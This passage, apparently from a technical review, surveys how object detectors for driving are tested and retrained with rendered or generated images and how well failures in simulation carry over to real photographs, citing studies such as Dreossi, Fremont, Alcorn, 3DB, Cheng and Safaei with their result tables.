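The 2018 study in which Dreossi and colleagues compared samplers was mainly about retraining. As in the test loop described earlier, the program searches for images on which SqueezeDet fails and records their settings in an error table. Once it has found enough failures or covered the space of settings, the researchers add the failing images to the training set and retrain the network. They repeat this until the network is accurate enough.

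The generator has 35 road photographs and pictures of 36 cars from the front or the rear. For each road, a person draws a trapezoid around the area where cars may stand and sets the size of a car at the trapezoid's near and far edges. The program calculates the sizes in between. This is quick, but a pasted car can't turn to an arbitrary angle, so the search can't find most failures that depend on yaw.

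Three of the samplers are the uniform, Halton and cross-entropy methods described earlier. The fourth draws scenes at random but rejects a failure that is too similar to one it has already kept. The distance between two scenes is the number of differences in background and car models, plus the ordinary geometric distance between their ten numerical settings, such as car positions and brightness. Failures must be at least 0.5 apart. For example, two pictures of the same car in slightly different places on the same road are 0.48 apart, so the sampler would keep only one.

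Some columns of the error table record settings the sampler controls, and others describe the resulting image, such as the car's colour or the type of road. For columns without a natural order, the program counts which combinations occur most often. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. This count alone does not show that the combination is unusually difficult, because it may also be common among all the generated images.

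For numerical columns, the program uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failing scenes are most spread out and gives each feature a weight. Dreossi and colleagues define a large weight as a sign that the feature's value hardly matters, but then conclude from large weights for position and brightness that the detector is sensitive to both. The definition fits the mathematics better, because a large weight means that failures occur across a wide range of values. The table is therefore more reliable for showing where failures are common than for explaining them.

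### Failing scenes against ordinary augmentation

The original network trained on 1,500 random images from the generator. For comparison, the researchers augmented half of these images in the ordinary way, by cropping, flipping or blurring them. They then added 750 failing images from each sampler instead. The table gives the results on a separate set of failing images, drawn equally from all four samplers.

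| Change to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 failures, uniform random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures, random with a minimum distance | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 750 failures, Halton | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 failures, cross-entropy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 failures, guided by the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Retraining on most sets of failing scenes raised both scores well above those from ordinary augmentation. The exception was cross-entropy sampling, which gave lower recall than ordinary augmentation, probably because it tends to collect similar failures. The error table gave almost the same result as uniform sampling but used only a third as many images.

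Part of every gain in the table may come from how the researchers chose the test images. They selected images on which the original network had failed. A new network would probably do better on these even without better training data, because it would make some of its errors on other images. Ordinary augmentation benefits from this effect too, so a fairer measure is the gap between retraining on failing scenes and ordinary augmentation, about 7 to 10 points of precision rather than the full 13 to 16.

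The comparison also lacks a version trained on 750 new random images. Uniform sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 tries, so such a set would contain only about eight failures. If training on that set had produced a similar gain, the benefit would have come from adding more scenes rather than from choosing the ones that failed.

### Three rounds of repair

Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the loop with uniform sampling. In each round they tried adding failing images equal to 8, 17, 35 or 50 percent of the original training set, and continued with the best network. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in percent.

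| Network | Random scenes | Failures from round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| After round 1 (17% added) | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| After round 2 (50% added) | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 (17% added) | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Each network scored badly on the failures the search had just found for it, and much better on them after retraining. Its accuracy on random scenes also rose slightly. But scores on the older failures fell a little in the third round, and adding more images did not always help. In that round, the network with 17 percent added images had a precision of 87.9 percent on the newest failures, compared with 77.0 percent for the network with 35 percent.

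The first three searches for new failures took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50. They call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. It applies only to scenes this generator can produce, because a search that never turns a car sideways doesn't test the detector on sideways cars.

### Adding overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed so that extra images alone could not explain any improvement. They replaced 250 randomly chosen images of the 5,000 in the "Matrix" training set with images from the overlap program, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

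| Training images | Matrix precision | Matrix recall | Overlap precision | Overlap recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 95% Matrix, 5% overlap | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the standard error of the difference in overlap precision is √((6.1² + 3.2²)/8), or 2.4 points. The gain of 6.1 points is then about 2.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The gain in recall is only about 1 standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

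By these averages, retraining mostly reduced false boxes. The detector drew about 35 fewer on the overlap images, but found only about six more of their 400 cars and still missed about 131. In the comparison with two cars in every image, where missed cars were the main problem, adding overlap images raised recall as well.

### Repairing one failing scene

The other experiment began with the single car that SqueezeDet had detected as three. The car's closeness seemed to be part of the cause, so Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the 4,000 general training images with new images of one close car. As alternatives, they tried images of close cars seen only at a shallow angle, and cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image. They tested the detector on 400 general scenes.

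| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failing image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |

The altered copies made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to one picture. Ordinary augmentation helped in Dreossi and colleagues' test, but that test applied it to hundreds of different scenes. The results here improve as the replacement images become more varied. Altered copies of one picture gave the worst results, images from one range of angles gave better ones, and images of any close car gave the best.

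Retraining on the close-car images gave the best result, but the detector then missed more cars. If the test set has equal numbers of scenes with one, two, three and four cars, it contains 1,000 cars, and the retrained detector drew about 60 fewer false boxes but missed about 11 more cars. Raising the confidence threshold can produce a similar trade-off without retraining. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, would show whether the retrained detector was better overall. The published figures for this experiment have no ± values, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

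### When the repair did not carry over

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether retraining on some objects also reduces errors on new ones, which neither of these studies did. For each of their 30 objects, they collected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and added 1,300 of them to the ImageNet training photographs. They trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on the combined set, then tested it on a million random poses of each object, and of seven new objects from the same classes as seven of the originals. The table gives median error rates.

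| Errors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, 30 known objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| All errors, 7 new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| High-confidence errors, known objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| High-confidence errors, new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The classifier had learned to recognise one particular school bus from almost any side, but not school buses in general. Still, its accuracy on new objects rose from almost zero to about 11 percent, and it made fewer confident mistakes.

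The researchers' labelling of the images may have made this worse. They created 30 new classes, one for each object, instead of adding the strange views of the bus to the existing school bus class. In the test, either label counted as correct, so the network never had to connect an overturned bus with ordinary photographs of buses. Alcorn and colleagues also suspect that it used the plain grey background to recognise the new classes, and then told the 30 objects apart by features other than shape, such as colour. They think many more 3D models might help, but they could not test this because no public collection was large and good enough.

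### What separates the successes from the failure

The successful tests used the same cars for training and testing. Dreossi and colleagues' 36 car pictures appear in both sets, as do the 13 models from Fremont and colleagues' game. Either detector could have learned what those particular cars look like when close or half hidden. A tester can check this with little extra work by leaving a few car models out of the training images and using only those in the test.

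Shared objects may not explain all of the difference between the studies, because Alcorn and colleagues used a classifier and full rotations in every direction, which are much harder than the views in the other two studies. But their results for known and new objects come from the same network and range of poses, so the gap between 6.7 and 89.2 percent must come mainly from the objects.

The close-car experiment suggests that varying the scenes matters as well as varying the objects. Panwar and colleagues found something similar with fog. For detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes, training on a mixture of fog densities improved the detection rate without requiring more data. A tester who finds that a detector fails at one density should therefore add scenes at several densities rather than hundreds at that one.

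Even with new car models and varied scenes, the training and test images can come from the same renderer. A detector may then learn how that renderer draws a nearby car's windows or shadow, which would help little with real images. Only a test on real images can rule this out.

### Are hard examples better than random ones on real images?

In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection*, Zanjani, Abati and colleagues (2025) tested this with nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. They used Gaussian splatting to turn each recording into a three-dimensional scene made of many small coloured blobs. A program then placed a vehicle or other object at a random free spot on the road, checked that it did not collide with anything and was not mostly hidden, and rendered a new image. They had about ten models of each kind of object to insert. The detectors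 predicted three-dimensional boxes and were tested only on real images.

| Training of a single-camera detector | Mean average precision | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 31.16 | 48.0 |
| Real images, trained for twice as long | 32.57 | 49.3 |
| Real images and images with inserted objects, also twice as long | 33.20 | 49.2 |

The images with inserted objects add 0.63 points, with no gain for cars. The total gain is 2.04 points, but 1.41 of these come from longer training on the real images, as the middle row shows. Many retraining studies do not include this check.

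The researchers also tried placing objects where the detector made its largest errors, or where other objects hid much of them. Neither method worked better than random placement. The researchers suggest that random positions and angles may work better because they are more varied. They also found that varying the placement of objects mattered more than varying their appearance.

This result seems to conflict with the case for retraining on failures, possibly because the detectors performed very differently before retraining. SqueezeDet failed on about 1 percent of random scenes from Dreossi and colleagues' generator, so random images would have produced few errors to retrain on. The nuScenes detector had an average precision of only 49 on cars, so many random placements were probably hard for it. Searching for failures may therefore be most useful for a detector that rarely fails, although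 neither study tested this directly.

### Editing a known weakness into photographs

Gains on real images can be much larger when none of the training photographs show the hard condition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on real photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or specially patterned camouflage.

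They then used an image-editing model, Qwen Image Edit, to add camouflage to the training photographs. When these images made up a quarter of the training data, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the score on uncamouflaged ones did not fall. The researchers also tried covering parts of the photographs with plain black bars, which raised the score to 62.6. Training on partly hidden vehicles, without realistic camouflage, was therefore enough to produce nearly half of the gain.

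Realism mattered for the rest. On foliage, the edited images scored 15.6 points higher than the black bars. But the editing model had not learned what the patterned camouflage looked like, and its images lowered the score on that type from 75.4 to 70.9. Fine-tuning the editing model on 14 pairs of images raised the score to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited images made up half of the training data. Removing the roughly 10 percent of edited images with visible faults, such as a missing gun barrel, made no consistent difference.

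These vehicles were mostly close and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The same method might help less with a distant or half-hidden car, where the detector also has to find the vehicle and draw a box around it.

Two other studies found larger gains for rare objects. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 20 percent synthetic data to nuScenes and raised mean average precision by 2.1 points overall and by 4.0 points for motorcycles, which are scarce in the real data. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026), adding generated signs to real training images multiplied YOLO26's score by 1.23 to 7.40. However, the test had only 84 signs, and simple pasting did as well as the generated images with the smallest amount of training data.

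### How much synthetic data to add

Recent results mostly favour training sets in which real images are the majority. Stein and colleagues varied the share of edited images in steps of 25 percent and measured mean average precision on real photographs.

| Share of edited images | Camouflaged vehicles | Uncamouflaged vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 86.6 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| 50% | 61.5 | 85.2 |
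| 75% | 63.8 | 81.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 72.4 |

When trained only on edited images, the detector did slightly worse on camouflaged vehicles than when trained without any. It did much worse, scoring 30.0, when the edited images came from another editing model, Flux. The researchers think the detector had learned to rely on traces of editing that real photographs do not contain.

Rendered street scenes show a similar limit. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images plus either 2,100 or 4,200 images made with Unreal Engine, a game engine. Adding 2,100 synthetic images improved detection on 517 real test images, and YOLO11m reached the best mean average precision, 0.758. Adding 4,200 cancelled the benefit. The real training and test images came from the same drives in one county, which favours real data,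 so synthetic images might be more useful on unfamiliar roads.

The same ratio of synthetic to real images can mean different things in different studies. Stein and colleagues always used 1,080 edited images and set the edited share by repeating their 360 real photographs. At 25 percent edited, the detector saw each real photograph nine times per pass, but there were three edited images for every distinct real one. By Zhu and colleagues' count, that training set is mostly synthetic. This may be one reason published ratios disagree. Zhu and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy peaked with four synthetic images for every real one.

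It also matters whether synthetic images are added to the real ones or replace them. Tan, Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, kept the total amount of training data fixed, so using more simulated data meant using less real data. They used an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary pictures. Mean average precision was 4.26 with only CARLA data and rose with every increase in the real share, to 15.69 when six sevenths of the data were real.

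The main exception is when there are no real training images of a condition. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) trained detectors to find airport runways from the air. In daytime, the best results needed both real and synthetic images. At night, a detector trained only on synthetic images did far better than one trained only on real images, because the real set had no night scenes.

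A tester choosing a mixture for a car detector therefore has to try several and test each on real images of both the hard case and ordinary traffic. For some conditions, real test images are scarce. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) could generate as much foggy training data as needed, but had only a small set of labelled photographs of real fog for testing.

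## Do failures in rendered scenes recur on real images?

Many failures in rendered scenes probably recur on real images, but the most direct evidence comes from an image classifier tested on household objects, not from a car detector. When researchers rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room, the classifier's result, right or wrong, stayed the same in 85 percent of cases. Studies that pair road photographs with synthetic versions find that agreement between the two depends on the detector and on how the synthetic image was made.

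### False alarms and false confidence

A test on rendered scenes can produce a false alarm, where the detector fails in simulation but would succeed on the real scene, or false confidence, where it passes in simulation but would fail in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that false alarms lead engineers to investigate faults in the simulator, while false confidence leaves real faults undiscovered.

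False alarms are easier to correct than false confidence because the tester has the failing scene and can look for a similar photograph. A case of false confidence is among the scenes that passed, so the tester can't tell which one to recheck.

Fremont and colleagues trained their SqueezeDet networks on images from the same game that supplied the test scenes, so we should be especially careful about assuming that the failures they found recur on real images. A detector trained on photographs may not share those failures, and may have others.

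Running the same detector on a render and a photograph of the same scene would test whether its failures recur on real images. Running a photograph-trained detector on the same game scenes would not answer this question, because the test images would still be renders.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

*3DB* compares how the image classifier ResNet-18 performs on rendered scenes and on matching photographs. The researchers had 3D models of a studio room and of several objects, along with the real room and objects. They rendered each object in many positions in the virtual room, then chose ten scenes per object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. For each scene, they placed the real object in the real room, using a phone app to match its position to the render, and photographed it.

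The classifier's result on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85 percent of cases. Since half the chosen scenes were failures, a simulation with no connection to reality would have matched about 50 percent of the time. Rendering may account for only some of the remaining 15 percent, because the researchers placed the objects by hand and small differences in position can change a classifier's answer.

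Results carried over to real images less reliably for metallic objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug and a sandal. Ordinary 3D scanning does not record how reflective a surface is and tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour. When the virtual drill turns, a bright spot that should slide across the metal stays in the same place on it. The researchers adjusted the surfaces by hand to reduce such errors. With only ten scenes per object, one scene changes an object's score by 10 points, so the difference between materials is tentative. The possible difference is still a concern for car tests because the outside of a car is mostly painted metal and glass.

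Comparing a render with a photograph of the same object in the same position separates the effect of the renderer from the effect of the object's shape and colour. In another part of the study, ResNet-18 recognised a rendered bowl in only 17.5 percent of easy views on a white background, against 84 percent of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. Because those photographs show other bowls, the gap could come from the renderer or from the shape and colour of the rendered bowl.

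### What 85 percent agreement can hide

In most test programs, failures make up far less than half of the scenes, and simulation with the same reliability can then miss most real failures. Suppose a detector fails on 10 percent of scenes in simulation, and 85 percent of both the passes and the failures hold in reality. Of 1,000 scenes, 100 fail in simulation, and 85 of those also fail in reality. The other 900 pass in simulation, but 135 of them fail in reality. Simulation therefore finds 85 of 220 real failures, or 39 percent. The real failure rate is 22 percent, more than twice the simulated rate.

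The two verdicts need not be equally reliable. Each row of the table would give 85 percent agreement on a set in which half the cases are failures, as in the room experiment, but the consequences for 1,000 ordinary scenes differ widely from row to row.

| Simulated failures that are real | Simulated passes that are real | Real failures | Found in simulation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 120 | 75 (63%) | 25 |
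| 85% | 85% | 220 | 85 (39%) | 15 |
| 95% | 75% | 320 | 95 (30%) | 5 |

The simulator in the last row produces the fewest false alarms and would probably impress its users most, but it misses 225 real failures. A tester who rebuilds only the scenes where the detector fails in simulation would not find them.

Checking the passes takes many more scenes. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of simulated passes are right, the tester would have to rebuild about 300 randomly chosen passing scenes and see no real failures. Rebuilding that many scenes is feasible with mugs in a studio but much harder with traffic. Fremont and colleagues re-ran simulated scenarios with a real vehicle. Searching existing driving recordings for matching scenes is cheaper.

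### Starting from real failures

Alcorn and colleagues collected internet photographs of objects in unusual poses that the classifier had mislabelled, then reproduced those poses with their 3D models. The classifier gets some real photographs of overturned buses and of buses very close to the lens wrong, which supports their claim that the failures are not confined to rendered images.

The exercise does not measure how often failures on renders recur on photographs, because the researchers began with photographs that the classifier had already mislabelled. Suppose the classifier mislabels every render of an overturned bus but only one in ten photographs of one. A search for mislabelled photographs would still find many that matched the failed renders, although nine in ten of the simulated failures would be false alarms.

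Alcorn and colleagues also made 116 pairs of photographs and matching renders to judge how realistic their renders looked. For each pair, they used Photoshop to replace the object in the photograph with matching background, then rendered their 3D model there in the same pose. Differences were visible when the two images were side by side, but most of the renders passed for photographs when shown alone. This test relied on human judgment, and a network may respond to details that people overlook.

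In the pose search by Ruan and colleagues, described earlier, only about half of the failures recurred when the researchers recreated the poses with real objects. Their search kept the worst pose, which may explain part of the difference from the room experiment. A scene can score badly because the pose is hard or because the generator drew it poorly. A search for the lowest score tends to select scenes with both problems, but a photograph of the same pose has no drawing errors. A directed search should therefore produce more false alarms than random sampling.

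### Four meanings of a faithful image

A room experiment compares only right and wrong answers. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four kinds of fidelity, which compare two images at different stages, from the pixels to the consequences for safety. Each definition starts with a description of a scene, such as "one car close ahead, one far ahead, rain", and compares a synthetic image s with a real image r that fits the description. In the table, f is the network, D measures distance, and ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses.

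| Kind of fidelity | Condition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Input | D(s, r) ≤ ε | The pixels |
| Feature | D(f_l(s), f_l(r)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer l | The network's internal features |
| Output | D(f(s), f(r)) ≤ ε | The network's complete output |
| Safety-aware | Same result for every object that matters to safety | Only the errors that could be dangerous |

Suppose the detector is part of an emergency braking system, for which only the near car matters. In the real image it misses both cars, but in the synthetic one it misses only the far car. The pair fails the safety-aware condition, because a test on the synthetic image would not reveal the dangerous failure to detect the near car. If the outputs differed only in whether the detector found the far car, the pair would meet the condition.

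Cheng and colleagues show that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network is locally robust. This means that no image within a certain distance of the synthetic one changes the output by more than the tolerance. If the real image lies within that distance, its output must be close too. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a render that people can't tell from a photograph may still produce a different result.

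The definitions are lenient in that they count a synthetic image as faithful if at least one real image that fits the description gives a matching result. Many photographs fit a description as loose as "a near car in rain", and a detector will miss the car in some of them, so almost any simulated miss could count as faithful. Comparing each synthetic image with one particular photograph is a much stricter test.

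### Ninety photographs and their synthetic versions

Cheng and colleagues made this stricter comparison with 90 KITTI photographs and three detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD300). They produced three main synthetic versions of each photograph. A style-transfer program made one by giving the photograph the look of a CARLA image. The image generator ControlNet made the other two, one from the outlines in the photograph and one from an estimate of the distance at each pixel.

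They excluded objects below a certain size in the image as too far away to matter, which they acknowledge is a crude substitute for a safety analysis. They then counted the remaining objects that a detector found in only one image of the pair. An object missed only in the photograph is false confidence, and one missed only in the synthetic version is a false alarm.

One of their examples shows why this count is more informative than a comparison of recall. Six cars in a photograph are large enough to matter, and the detector finds four of them. In the synthetic version, it finds the two it had missed but misses one it had found, for a total of five. Recall differs by only one car, although the result changed for three.

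Cheng and colleagues also adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. Each setting ran from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, which gives 125 combinations. The table shows the number of disagreements over all 90 pairs, from the best combination to the worst.

| Detector | CARLA-like style | Painted from outlines | Painted from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
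| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

For all three detectors, results on the CARLA-like images differed least from results on the photographs. For SSD300, though, the CARLA-like images were only two objects better than the images painted from outlines, and with poor settings they were worse. For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the method of making the images mattered far more than the settings.

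These results do not show that CARLA itself is faithful. Cheng and colleagues made every image in the table from the photograph it was compared with, so the scene's arrangement stayed the same. A real CARLA render would have different car models, trees and buildings. Style transfer may have done best simply because it changed the photograph least, whereas ControlNet repainted every car from an outline or a distance map.

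The best settings also differed between detectors. For the CARLA-like images, agreement was highest for FCOS with contrast raised by 20 percent, for Faster R-CNN with contrast lowered by 10 percent, and for SSD300 with contrast lowered by 20 percent. A renderer tuned to one detector may therefore suit another poorly. Li and colleagues similarly found that one detector's weather limits do not fit another.

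The best tuning settings produced 12 to 19 percent fewer disagreements on CARLA-like images than the worst settings. The gain over unadjusted images is probably smaller, since those images may have fewer disagreements than the worst settings produced. Cheng and colleagues chose the best of 125 combinations using the same 90 pairs on which they measured the gain, so some of it may be due to chance. They left a test on separate pairs for later work.

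Excluding small objects made a larger difference for Faster R-CNN than for FCOS. At the best settings for each measure, Faster R-CNN had 462 disagreements on the CARLA-like images when every object counted and 215 when small ones were excluded. FCOS had 112 and 105. A tester who counts every object might conclude that the synthetic images are useless for Faster R-CNN, even though more than half of the disagreements concern objects too small to matter by this rule.

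In a fourth version, ChatGPT described each photograph and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. The generator did not reliably put the right number of vehicles in the right places, so Cheng and colleagues could not match individual cars and could compare only how often a detector missed nearby objects in the two sets. The two sets can have the same miss rate even if the detector fails in entirely different scenes.

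### The same output from different evidence

A network can give the same output for a photograph and its rendered counterpart while relying on different parts of each. A steering network, for example, might produce the same angle from the lane markings in the photograph and from an artefact in the sky in the render. The agreement would be a coincidence, and the outputs could differ on the next scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a measure of this problem called decisive-feature fidelity.

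For each image, a program searches for the smallest change that alters the network's output. The pixels it must change form a map of the evidence behind that output. The program averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, then takes the mean squared difference between the maps for the photograph and the render. A small difference means the network relied on similar parts of both images.

Safaei and colleagues tested the measure on 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of some KITTI drives in which the camera follows the same path. The Virtual KITTI 2 images are true renders, unlike the images in the test with 90 photographs. One network predicted a steering angle, another marked the drivable part of the road, and the third marked lane lines. On pairs held out for testing, the rank correlation between output agreement and the difference in evidence lay between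 −0.21 and 0.13, where 0 means no relationship, so matching outputs were a poor guide to matching evidence.

*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to the maps. A separate network assigns each part of the image to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky, and the program averages the evidence in each class. In the rendered images, the steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. A simulator developer can use such a list to decide what to redraw first. The paper's pass limits describe one set of images, and the researchers do not offer them as safety guarantees.

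A weak correlation with output agreement could also mean that the evidence maps are mostly noise. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, checked this by adding a false cue, a small patch, to road images. They trained one copy of the steering network to predict the angle from the patch's brightness. They trained a second copy on the same kind of images with an uninformative patch, so it still had to use the road.

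On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original network's prediction. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, so it was possible to tell which one was reading the patch from the evidence maps but not from the outputs. The patch received 3.5 times as much of the evidence as expected by chance in the copy that read it, and 0.7 times as much in the other. The patch-reading copy's evidence also differed from the original network's by 2.1 times as much as the other copy's did.

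This is good evidence that the measure can detect when a steering network steers for the wrong reason. A similar test did not work for the other two tasks. Safaei and colleagues also computed the maps by a second method. The two methods' rankings of the image pairs had a correlation of 0.87 for drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The planted cue therefore worked on the steering network, where the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. Safaei and colleagues accordingly recommend the measure for screening whole sets of images, not for ranking individual generators.

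Attempts to improve synthetic images with the measure have given conflicting results. In the first study, Safaei and colleagues trained a small network to choose an image generator's settings, which brought the evidence closer on held-out pairs for all three tasks. In the later study, they retrained the generator and tested it on 96 pairs. None of the nine guided versions was significantly better than the ordinary one. It is unclear why the results differ, because both the training method and the test had changed. The 96 pairs may also be too few to detect a modest gain.

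All three studies used steering and segmentation networks, not car detectors, and *Quantifying Fidelity* lists detection as future work. Explaining a detector's output is harder because it returns a separate box for each car, and a missed car has no box to explain. A tester could instead explain the highest confidence among all candidate boxes near the missed car, including those below the threshold. The studies also do not test whether a large difference in evidence predicts that a simulated failure will not recur on a photograph, which would be useful to know.

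### How companies and researchers judge the gap

Companies rely on simulation despite these uncertainties. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners said they move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. Simulation also lets them run rare situations in large numbers and makes it easier to isolate a fault.

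They were selective about which tests to move to simulation. They thought a simulator good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its route through traffic might be unsuitable for testing its cameras. Several considered perception especially hard to simulate, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly to reproduce. Some saw promise in Gaussian splatting but said that materials and reflections remain hard to imitate. This fits the weaker results for metal objects in the room experiment.

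The practitioners had no established way to decide when a simulated scene is realistic enough. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts, and they interviewed the practitioners but did not observe their work. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why companies use simulation than of how well it predicts real failures.

Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, selected from 4,195 publications. Camera perception was the most common perception topic, with 56 studies. Of the 235 studies, 94 percent report some kind of measurement or validation. But just 45 of the 103 studies that only propose a way to reduce the gap directly compare simulated results with real or matched ones, which is another reason for caution.

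The choice of measure also limits the conclusions. Only 61 studies combine measures from more than one group, such as image similarity, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. A method can make rendered streets look more like photographs without making a detector fail on the same cars in both. The counts describe published studies, so they do not give the share of simulated failures that recur. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite cases where failures carried over only partly to a physical vehicle, and others where different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

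The practitioners' confidence and the reviewers' caution are easier to reconcile if we separate using a simulator to find failures from using it to show that failures are rare. In the example with 1,000 scenes and verdicts that are right 85 percent of the time, a scene that fails in simulation has an 85 percent chance of failing in reality, compared with 22 percent for a scene picked at random, so the simulator is a very good way to find scenes worth checking. But it misses 61 percent of the scenes that fail in reality, so it would be a poor basis for claiming that failures are rare.

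Even tests on perfectly realistic images may not show how the detector in a car will behave. A practitioner told Song and colleagues that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. Companies that compress their networks therefore repeat the simulated tests on the converted version.

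## How can matching real scenes be found, and how common are they?

A tester can search existing recordings for real scenes like a failing synthetic scene instead of rebuilding it. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search with the scenario program that describes the failure. An algorithm checks labelled photographs for scenes that the program could have produced, and the tester then runs the detector on those photographs.

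### What counts as a match

Each photograph needs a map of the roads and a label that lists each object's class, position and heading. The label matches a program if every object in the program can be paired with a different labelled object so that the program could have produced the labelled values. Leftover labelled objects are ignored, so a photograph with five cars can match a program with two. A scene can match even if the program was unlikely to produce it.

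The query ignores any feature that appears only in the program or only in the label, so it can match a much broader set of scenes than the kind that caused the original failure. When SqueezeDet reported one car as three, for example, the car's model, closeness and viewing angle all seemed to contribute. If the labels contain only class, position and heading, a query can find close cars seen from that angle, but it can't select the car's model. The detector might then do well on the matches because they show other car models.

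### Checking one photograph

One of Kim and colleagues' example programs puts the camera car on a road and a second car directly ahead of it, with a gap of 4 to 10 metres. The second car must not be in an intersection.

Suppose a label puts the camera car at (0, 0), facing north along a road. Car A is in the next lane, with its centre at (3.5, 9), and car B is straight ahead at (0, 12.5). All three cars are 4.5 metres long, so the centre of a car directly ahead with a gap of g metres is at (0, 4.5 + g).

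The algorithm first sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. In this case the order is the camera car's position, its heading, the other car's position and the other car's heading. The algorithm then translates each feature into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula can be true given the labelled value.

1. The camera car must be on the road, and its labelled position is (0, 0). This is possible, so the algorithm fixes the position at (0, 0) in all later formulas.
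2. The camera car must face the direction of traffic, and its labelled heading is north. This is also possible, and the algorithm fixes the heading.
3. The algorithm tries car A as the second car. It needs a gap g between 4 and 10 for which (0, 4.5 + g) equals (3.5, 9). There is none, so the algorithm rejects this assignment.
4. It starts again with car B. A gap of 8 metres gives (0, 12.5), so the position is possible.
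5. Car B's heading is one that the program could produce.
6. With all values fixed, the algorithm checks the remaining requirement. Car B is not in an intersection, so the photograph matches.

Fixing each value keeps the formulas short. A single formula for the whole program would give the same answer, but Kim and colleagues found that solvers could handle it only in toy examples. Some features still have to share a formula. For example, if a program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the curb, the label does not record that spot, so the solver must look for one that suits both cars.

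If car B were 30 centimetres to the left, no gap would work and the photograph would not match. Real cars are rarely aligned that exactly, so the tester has to write some tolerance into the program. In a scenario with two-way traffic, Kim and colleagues allow a car to be up to a metre on either side of the line and up to 15 degrees off the direction of the road.

### A search through 700 photographs

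Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 photographs from nuScenes with five programs. Three people searched the same photographs using written descriptions of the scenarios. The second column counts only the photographs that all three people chose.

| Scenario | Matches found by people | Matches found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
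| Two vehicles crossing an intersection ahead | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
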